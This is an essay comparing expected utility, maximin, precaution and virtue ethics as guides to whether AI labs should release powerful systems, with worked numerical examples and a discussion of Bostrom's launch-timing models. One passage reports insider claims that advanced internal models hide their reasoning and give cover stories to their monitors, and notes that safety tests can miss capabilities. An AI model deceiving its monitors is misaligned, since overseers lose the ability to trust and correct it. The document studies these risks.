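# Virtue ethics, expected utility and precaution as guides to decisions about AI risk

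## Deciding to deploy an AI system whose dangers are poorly known

A company that has trained an AI system stronger than any yet released must decide whether to release it, hold it back for more testing, keep it for its own use, or shelve it. The company does not know how dangerous the system is, and the harm may be an irreversible catastrophe. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have long studied such choices, and their advice falls into four broad approaches: maximize expected utility, guard against the worst case, follow the precautionary principle, or deliberate as a person of good character would.

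Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, now face this decision. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Her article drew on more than two dozen sources. She also reported that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some insiders think the companies should stop training new ones altogether. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

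### Options, states, outcomes and values

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, breaks a problem like this into options, states and outcomes. The options are what the decider can do. The states are the ways the world might be that matter to the choice but lie outside the decider's control. Each combination of an option and a state gives an outcome, which has a number for how good or bad it is.

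Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that may or may not be seaworthy. Going is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. These values form a table with two rows and two columns, and most of decision theory is about how to make a choice from such a table.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, divide the decision into two steps. The decider first eliminates any dominated option, meaning one that does no better than some alternative in any state and worse in at least one. Almost all researchers accept this step. The decider then chooses from the remaining options, but no method for doing so is uniquely correct, because the best option usually depends on the state. For example, going is best if a boat is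 sound, and staying is best if it leaks. Much of the disagreement among the four approaches concerns this second step, and some concerns whether to start with a table of options and states at all.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How to take the second step depends partly on what the decider knows about the probabilities. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when she knows them, and "under uncertainty" when she knows them only in part or not at all. Someone who knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 40% is deciding under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, with dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair. Using exact probabilities in any other case is a simplification, though often a useful one.

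An expert's precise figure does not remove this uncertainty, because experts make mistakes. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) argues that for everyone else, the chance that the expert is wrong may be the larger part of the danger. He imagines checking a revolver carefully and concluding that it is empty. He would then say he knows it is unloaded, but if somebody pointed it at his head and asked whether they could pull the trigger, he would say no, and he thinks that answer perfectly reasonable. The evidence is the same, but with so much more at stake, he stops treating a near-certainty as a certainty. A laboratory whose safety tests have found no problems is in much the same position when it is about to release the system to millions of people.

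Under deep uncertainty, the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the possible outcomes or how to value them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, attributes this partly to the lack of an agreed model of how the system in question works. Advanced AI fits this description rather well. Mills's sources disagree about whether the problem of controlling the strongest models has a technical solution. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur. Reasonable people will also differ over how to weigh a year of delayed medical research against a small chance of disaster.

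A decision table also assumes, whatever its probabilities, that its columns cover every possible state. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) consider a residual state, described only as "none of the above", which classical decision theory treats as impossible. They propose giving every state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how far it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so an analyst can take one state more seriously without taking the others less seriously. For the residual state, they set limits on how good or bad the outcomes could be instead of guessing at their distribution. It is unclear whether anyone could defend such limits for an AI failure that nobody has imagined yet.

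### Four approaches in brief

A theorist's assumptions about what people know can determine which decision rule looks sensible. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing a social order without knowing what place they would have in it. Rawls assumed that they had no idea of the probabilities, and he concluded that they would pick the society whose worst position is as good as possible. Harsanyi assumed that they knew their chance of landing in any position equaled the share of the population that holds it, and had them maximize expected utility.

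An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under the first approach, the right choice is the option with the highest expected utility. If the boat in Thoma's example has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 and staying has one of 100, so the would-be sailor should go.

Guarding against the worst case usually means following maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under maximin the sailor stays home, because her worst outcome is 100 if she stays and 20 if she sails. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice, across all possible states, is smallest.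 Under minimax regret she sails, because staying could leave her 100 short and sailing only 80.

Under the various versions of the precautionary principle, a serious threat can justify protective action before the science is settled. The versions in the 1992 Rio Declaration and European Union law cover cases where scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment but cannot yet show that it exists.

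A virtue ethicist starts with the person choosing and asks what someone with humility, courage and prudence would do. Humility means knowing the limits of one's own knowledge and acting accordingly. Courage means facing danger for good reasons and to the right degree. Prudence is practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*) applied to choice, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and weigh it well. Athanassoulis and Ross (2010), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Making Decisions about Risk*, hold that a reasonable risk is one that a virtuous person would take, and that general rules can guide her judgement of the case but cannot replace it.

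People use each of these approaches both as a rule for choosing and as a standard for judging someone who has chosen, and it is easy to confuse the two uses. Thoma makes this distinction for expected utility. Someone who sails on a hunch has acted rationally by that standard if sailing did have the highest expected utility, even though she calculated nothing. The theory might be a good standard but a bad guide if most people miscalculate and would do better with a rule of thumb.

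Virtue ethics also has both uses, but it judges a person's reasons as well as the choice. Athanassoulis and Ross describe a parent who can either bet half her salary on the horses or spend it on her children's food and the household bills. If she passes up the bet, she does what a virtuous person would do, whatever her motive, but whether she deserves praise depends on her reasons. If she bets and wins, she has still chosen badly. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that carelessly released an AI system would not have decided well, even if no harm resulted.

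### The release example

To be compared fairly, the approaches must be applied to the same decision with the same numbers. This section uses an invented decision, the release example, with invented figures. A laboratory can release its system now, delay a year for testing, or shelve the system for good. The system may be safe, may have a fault that a year of testing would find and fix (probability *p*₁), or may have a fault that testing would miss (probability *p*₂).

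| | Safe (98.9%) | Fault that a year of testing would find and fix (*p*₁ = 1%) | Fault that testing would miss (*p*₂ = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Delay a year | 90 | 90 | −10,000 |
| Shelve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, and only the proportions matter. A safe system released immediately does 100 units of good, and waiting a year reduces that by 10. A catastrophe does 10,000 units of harm. The two probabilities are starting defaults, because published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ far too much to provide agreed values. The laboratory cannot rule out any option as dominated, because releasing is best if the system is safe, delaying is best if testing would find the fault, and shelving is best if testing would miss it.

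There is considerable evidence for including the last column. Laboratories use test results to decide whether to restrict or delay a system. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the usual tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses, and they can miss some of its capabilities. For example, testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. A more awkward problem, according to Mills's sources, is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a cover story to the people monitoring them.

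The car industry has met faults of this sort. Before airbags came into wide use around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies representing people of many body weights, including infants and pregnant women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that inflating airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. Engineers studied the accidents and cut the injuries substantially. No one could make a similar correction in the release example, because the −10,000 stands for harm that comes before anyone can learn from it.

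The row of zeros is also a simplification, because it assumes that a shelved system does nothing. A laboratory that keeps using a model in its own research has not shelved it in this sense, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Shelving one system also does not stop others from building another. In the variant of the example with a rival, shelving leaves a probability *r* that the rival causes the same catastrophe (−10,000), which releasing or delaying would prevent. The payoff in the bottom row is then −10,000 with probability *r* and 0 otherwise, whatever the condition of the laboratory's own system.

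Governments face a version of this problem in deciding whether to join a proposed treaty to halt frontier AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes what a nation could lose by deciding wrongly either way. A nation that halts by mistake forgoes economic, military and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that never signed, whereas continuing by mistake leads to human extinction. Green's *Six Approaches to Making Ethical Decisions in Cases of Uncertainty and Risk* describes an older precedent. The Manhattan Project continued for fear that Nazi Germany would get the atomic bomb first, even though some of the project's scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

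The variant makes the strong assumption that going ahead would forestall the rival. A release might just as well spur competitors on, in which case some of *r* belongs in the other two rows.

### What the table leaves out

Any table small enough to use omits something. Thoma reports a test proposed by the philosopher James Joyce, under which a person may rely on a small table to the extent that she has good reason to think a complete one would lead her to the same decision. Adding a row for release to a few trusted customers, or a column for a fault that does only moderate damage, could meet some objections to the release example. Other omissions are harder to repair this way because they concern the people involved.

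Athanassoulis and Ross distinguish the person who decides, the person who may suffer and the person who may gain. There is less to object to when these are all the same person, as with a solo climber. The most troubling case is when the decider may gain and somebody else may be hurt. They compare a careful lorry driver, who hits a child that runs into the road, with a man who plays Russian roulette on someone else. Both knowingly expose others to a risk of death. But road users know about the danger of traffic, all benefit from it, and share the risk more or less equally, as do the driver's own children. The roulette victim is unaware of the danger, gains nothing and bears the whole risk so that the other man can have a thrill.

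A powerful AI system resembles both cases in some ways. Its benefits could spread widely, and a global catastrophe would also harm the laboratory's staff. But most of the people exposed to the risk have never agreed to it, and the company takes the profits. The figure of −10,000 is the same in both cases.

The table also leaves out the people making the choice. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. If the complaint is true, it might be a reason to doubt the probabilities those executives supply, but it changes none of the values in the table. Executives who release a system after months of honest doubt choose the same row as executives who release it to please their shareholders.

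## Maximizing expected utility and what it says about timing

Written as a formula, the expected utility of an option is

EU(option) = Σ P(state) × *u*(option, state)

Maximizing this sum means treating a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 100, even if the 10,000 stands for a catastrophe. Many people resist this consequence, though the rule itself looks like common sense. Supporters of the rule accept the consequence for two main reasons.

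### Why maximize expected utility?

The older reason is that the rule works well over many choices. Someone who takes a long series of independent gambles of similar size will very probably get an average result close to the average expected value, so she does best over the series by choosing the highest expected value each time. Insurance companies make money this way. The argument is weaker for a choice that could end the series. A laboratory that delays in the release example still runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If it took that risk with 1,000 systems in a row, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, and there might be no later systems to make up for the loss.

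The other reason does not depend on repetition. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered a person who ranks lotteries with known probabilities, and they laid down conditions, or axioms, that her ranking should meet:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Otherwise she might pay to swap C for B, pay again to swap B for A, and then pay to swap A for C, which leaves her where she started but poorer.
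- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both cases.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. "Utility" is a scale that represents her preferences, and it need not be proportional to money or years of life. Someone who turns down a coin toss between doubling her remaining years and dying immediately still meets the conditions, because she values the years she already has more than the extra ones. The theorem therefore doesn't specify what numbers she should put into the formula, and most of the disagreement about AI is over those numbers.

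Critics attack independence more than any other axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices. In the first, a person can have a million for certain, or take an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she can have an 11% chance of a million or a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second, and no utility function fits both answers. Leonard Savage, a statistician who defended expected utility, at first gave the same two answers, but on reflection he decided that he had made a mistake and changed one of them. Others think it is reasonable to give extra weight to certainty. Their view matters for AI because, in the basic release example, shelving is the only option with a certain outcome.

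### Probabilities when nobody knows the odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which nobody can do with a new AI system. Savage removed this assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from a person's preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts. He illustrates his best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. If the businessman would buy it knowing that the Republican would win, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat would win, Savage says he should buy it without knowing who will win. From this and further axioms, Savage proved that a consistent person acts as if she had a utility function and a definite probability for every possible state of the world.

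These probabilities are subjective. They measure how strongly a person believes something, and can be found by offering her bets. Suppose the head of a laboratory can choose between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if her system has a fault that testing would miss, and the second if she draws the single red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls. If she is indifferent between the bets, her probability for the fault is 0.1%. A follower of Savage would therefore say that even under deep uncertainty, the laboratory should keep using the formula with its best estimates and revise them as evidence comes in.

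Expected utility theory treats disagreement among experts the same way. Suppose the laboratory estimates *p*₂, the chance of a fault that testing would miss, at 0.1%, while an outside critic estimates it at 10%. If the laboratory gives its own estimate a 90% chance of being right and the critic's a 10% chance, it should use the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%. Nearly all of that comes from the critic's estimate, even though the laboratory thinks it is probably wrong. The calculation therefore accounts for Hansson's worry that the expert may be mistaken, and here that possibility has a large effect on the result.

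Critics object that such figures are guesses. Someone who answers 0.1% might have answered 2% on another day, and the best option may differ between the two. Defenders reply that any choice implies an estimate. A laboratory that delays a system when it could have shelved it has acted as though *p*₂ were low enough to justify that, so it may as well state the number and let other people argue with it. This is a good reason to write the estimates down, but less clearly a reason to trust a decision that would change if they were revised slightly.

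### The release example

At the default probabilities, the laboratory should delay:

| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.989 × 100 − 0.011 × 10,000 | −11.1 |
| Delay a year | 0.999 × 90 − 0.001 × 10,000 | 79.9 |
| Shelve | 0 | 0 |

If the system has a fault that testing would miss, releasing and delaying end equally badly, so *p*₂ hardly affects the choice between them. Delaying loses 10 units if the system is safe and gains 10,090 if testing would find the fault. It is therefore better than releasing when *p*₁, the probability of a fault that testing would find and fix, is above about 0.1%, a tenth of the default. The choice between delaying and shelving depends only on *p*₂. Delaying is better when 90 × (1 − *p*₂) exceeds 10,000 × *p*₂, which is true when *p*₂ is below about 0.9%. The laboratory that took its outside critic seriously arrived at 1.09%,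 so it should shelve the system.

Delaying would remain the best option even if a year of testing used up almost 90 of the 100 units of benefit. This result is more sensitive to the size of the catastrophe. If the harm were 90,000 units instead of 10,000, delaying would score just below zero and shelving would be best.

If there is a rival, shelving has an expected utility of −10,000 × *r*, where *r* is the chance that the rival causes the catastrophe. Even immediate release then beats shelving once *r* passes about 0.11%. If *r* is 1%, the laboratory should prefer delay to shelving until *p*₂ reaches about 1.9%, twice the earlier limit. The risk from a rival thus makes much more risk acceptable to the laboratory, provided that going ahead would forestall the rival.

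### Launching superintelligence now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), is the most detailed application of this kind of reasoning to the pace of AI. Bostrom considers when humanity should launch superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and measures outcomes in years of life. He takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which covers only the interests of people who already exist, whereas an impersonal perspective would also cover everyone who might be born later.

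Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. She might die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill her before long. He rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left (a global life expectancy of about 73, less a median age of a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would produce medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, and at a constant 0.07% people would live about 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If *x*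 is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the risk afterwards, so that life expectancy is 1/*m*₀ in the first case and 1/*m*₁ in the second. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better when (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which rearranges to

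*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cut-off rises to 98.6%.

The 97% cut-off is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If medicine only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40 and the cut-off would drop to a third. The 97% figure also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a launch might instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If, for illustration, a failed launch meant 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good, the condition would be 1,400 × (1 − *x*) − 1,400 × *x* > 40 and the cut-off would be about 49%.

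### How long to wait

A patient can also put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom therefore lets the launch happen at any time *t*. The probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r* (a different quantity from the rival's *r* in the release example). Expected remaining years of life are

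*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years she would gain. Waiting makes success more likely but also makes it more likely that she dies first. The two effects balance at

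*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, for example, *r* is about 0.105, the bracket comes to about 1.07, and *t** is about eight months. Equivalently, it is best to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This threshold is roughly 19% for progress of 10% a year and about 3.4% for progress of 50% a year, whether the risk began at 20% or 99%. The calculation can therefore favor waiting for years and then launching with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

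The rule also explains why long delays are best when the starting risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year, and just under one year if it falls by 99% a year. Waiting reduces the risk only slightly when progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough when progress is very fast.

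Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. He first discounts the future at 3% a year, so that later years count for less. Next he makes life after the launch twice as good as life before it. Finally he lets each extra year of life be worth a little less than the last, using a standard function with a curvature parameter, γ, of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. (At γ = 0 every extra year would be worth the same.) These are some of the best delays from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with each row keeping the changes made in the rows above it:

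| | 20% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 1% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 80% initial risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | Launch now | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
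| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting has a large effect because the benefit lies so far ahead. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. A better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect, but only up to a point. Once that life is attractive enough, making it a thousand times better changes little, because the main concern is already to live to see it. Bostrom concludes that the general picture holds under all these changes, which is about right for the size of the risk at launch. With all three changes, an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the launch still happens at a risk of about 21%. The length of the delay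 varies much more, as the second column shows.

### A pause at the end, and tests

Bostrom thinks safety research is less likely to advance at a steady pace than to move fastest just after AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities) first exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. The best pause before deployment is zero if the initial risk is 1%, 3.6 months if it is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each nonzero pause ends exactly when progress slows from one rate to the next, so the lengths depend largely on the schedule he assumed. Nobody has measured how fast safety research would go at that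 stage.

Bostrom often finds that a decider who can also speed up the earlier stage should do so. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where AGI would normally take five years and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

The death rate before the launch matters as well. If the world became more dangerous as AGI approached, the pause should be shorter. If doctors learned to prevent aging without AGI, it should be longer, since people would lose less by waiting. In the scenario with AGI available immediately and an initial risk of 50%, this medical advance would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people also discounted the future at only 1.5% a year. One forum reader fairly complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such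 an advance is, although it could change the answer so much. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but gave no number.

His last addition is safety testing. The decider does not know the initial risk and treats seven values, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. She runs a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails its test 30% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence that the risk is low, and the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They are still useful because she can launch early after a run of passes and delay after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance.

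*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that better information does not always lead to more caution. In the scenario just described, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to just over 5 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second scenario, with faster progress in the middle years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises in both. Bostrom points out that these results require decision-makers who are willing to act on a failed test.

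He also warns that nobody has the control over launch dates that he assumes in the models. A badly designed pause might drive the work to less scrupulous developers or into military programs. It might also let computing power accumulate, making progress more sudden when it resumes. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends automatically once a competitor catches up. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

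### The same rule with different values

Bostrom once drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same rule. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he adopted the impersonal perspective and counted everyone who might live if humanity spread through space. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste only a small fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the 2026 models, a few years is often too long to wait. He did not change the rule or become more optimistic about AI in between. He changed whose lives count. (Stakes as vast as those of 2003 also give great weight to minuscule probabilities, which is a problem in its own right.)

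Even a modest concern for later generations makes the optimal launch date much later. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone born after them. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to about 11 years. Those alive today would still expect about 1,000 more years each, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The sacrifice is small relative to the reduction in risk, which makes the early launch dates look fragile.

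The shape of the utility function matters as much as the number of people it covers. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction, δ. Society chooses how many years to run it. One more year brings 10% more consumption and a probability δ of losing everything, so it is worth running the AI as long as

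δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ 10%

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because economists value a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, an extra purchase means less to them and staying alive means relatively more, so *v* rises until it is time to stop.

If δ is 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility. Jones calls this γ, as Bostrom does, but Jones's γ applies to consumption and Bostrom's to years of life. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), *v* rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the total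 risk is 2%. If δ is 2% instead, the limit for *v* is 5, which Americans have already passed, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls his values for δ made up, and an error of one percentage point is enough to change the answer from 40 years to none.

When γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, so not even infinite wealth would justify a large risk of extinction. Jones finds an important exception when AI also makes people live longer. Extra years of life are measured in the same units as the lives at risk, and they lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. This largely explains why Bostrom's cut-offs are so high. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring very long lives has reason to expect something closer to Jones's cautious results.

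Counting only people alive today does not always favor haste, either. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his cases, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

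People alive today also differ in what they stand to gain, which a single figure for humanity hides. In Jones's growth model, the poor have more reason than the rich to gamble on much higher living standards. Bostrom likewise finds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, the best launch date is earlier.

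### Would the argument approve killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A forum reader applied this to a case in which someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% today. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the deal is worth taking by the first calculation. Almost everyone would find it monstrous. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction even worse than the deal, since the surviving 3% could have descendants.

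In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and that calling that level of risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. However, the paper's own tables of cut-offs are headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. Some people also care about inequality, and an outcome in which most people die and the rest get 1,400 years of life is extremely unequal.

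The reader replied that the later models have the same problem, but with smaller percentages. For instance, with an initial risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%.

The objection succeeds against using average life-years as the whole measure of a good outcome. It does not refute expected utility, because a decision-maker can give killing or inequality a large negative value and still maximize expected utility. But the 97% figure would then no longer hold, since it counted only years of life. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing also helps less than it may seem, because a laboratory that launches a system with a known 32% chance of killing everyone is doing something to other people, and it is hard to describe that as merely letting technology advance.

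In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper more broadly. He admires Bostrom's earlier work but is dismayed by this paper. He objects that it leaves out what people want for the world after their own deaths, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also expects readers to conclude that speed is good, and he accuses Bostrom of making it easy to answer any protest by saying that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström is very worried about policymakers reading the paper.

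Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from forum readers. He wrote that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view, and that philosophers often work out what a single part implies. He also argued that voters and governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people. That may describe how governments behave, but it is a weak reason to think they should behave that way.

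Häggström's most serious objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. The heart patient chooses her own operation, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk, and Häggström thinks developers should first have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. When a forum reader made a similar point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. He is right, and a patient needs to know the odds before she can decide. But a surgeon who has calculated that an operation would lengthen his patient's life still needs her permission to perform it.

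## Maximin and other rules that need no single probability

In the release example, raising *p*₂, the chance of a fault that testing would miss, from 0.1% to 1.09% changed the option with the highest expected utility from delaying to shelving. A laboratory that cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth may want a rule that does not depend on either.

*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without probabilities. The oldest, from Laplace, is to treat all states as equally likely, which fills in the missing probabilities instead of doing without them. The others are maximin, from the statistician Abraham Wald; minimax regret, from Savage; and a rule that combines the best and worst outcomes, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz.

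### Maximin and the value of a guarantee

In symbols, the maximin rule is

max over options [ min over states *u*(option, state) ]

Wald studied how to choose statistical methods. As Dominitz and Manski explain, he had the statistician commit to a method before seeing any data, and scored each method in each possible state by its average result over repeated samples. Under maximin, the statistician picks the method whose lowest score across the possible states is highest.

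In the release example, the worst outcome is −10,000 for releasing, −10,000 for delaying and 0 for shelving, so a laboratory following maximin shelves. It would do the same if *p*₂ were one in a trillion. If it couldn't shelve, maximin would give it no reason to prefer delaying to releasing, because their worst outcomes are equal, even though a year of testing would prevent one of the two catastrophes.

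Rawls made the best-known case for choosing this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he advised the people in his thought experiment to choose a society as if an enemy were going to assign their place in it. They cannot repeat or renegotiate the choice, and all their later prospects depend on it. Rawls thought maximin was rational under three conditions, which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner later built into a precautionary principle:

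- The decider has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
- She can live with the outcome that maximin guarantees, and cares relatively little about gaining more.
- Every other option could lead to something she could not accept.

Rawls later said that the first condition matters least. If the other two hold, a chooser who gambles can gain little that she wants and could lose everything, so she has good reason to refuse even if she has some idea of the odds.

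A laboratory with a dangerous system seems to meet the first and third conditions, but people disagree about the second. Someone young and healthy in a rich country may find life without the new system acceptable. Bostrom's heart patient, however, is guaranteed nothing worth having if she stays as she is. Much of the disagreement over whether to guard against the worst case in AI is therefore about how bad the present is.

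Rawls also thought of his choosers as trustees, who may not gamble with the basic liberties of the people they represent. An AI laboratory's executives likewise take risks on behalf of billions of people, though nobody appointed them to do so.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. She can take the Chicago job only if she flies there, and the plane might crash. If she judges each option by its worst outcome, she has to take the dull job, however safe flying is, and by the same reasoning she should never cross a street.

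Rawls agreed that maximin would be irrational as a rule for all decisions, and said he had proposed it only as a rule of thumb for the special circumstances he described. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) he also distinguished this rule from the maximin criterion of fairness, which favors the worst-off members of society, and gave reasons for the criterion that do not depend on the rule. A government can therefore give priority to the poor without planning for the worst case in every decision.

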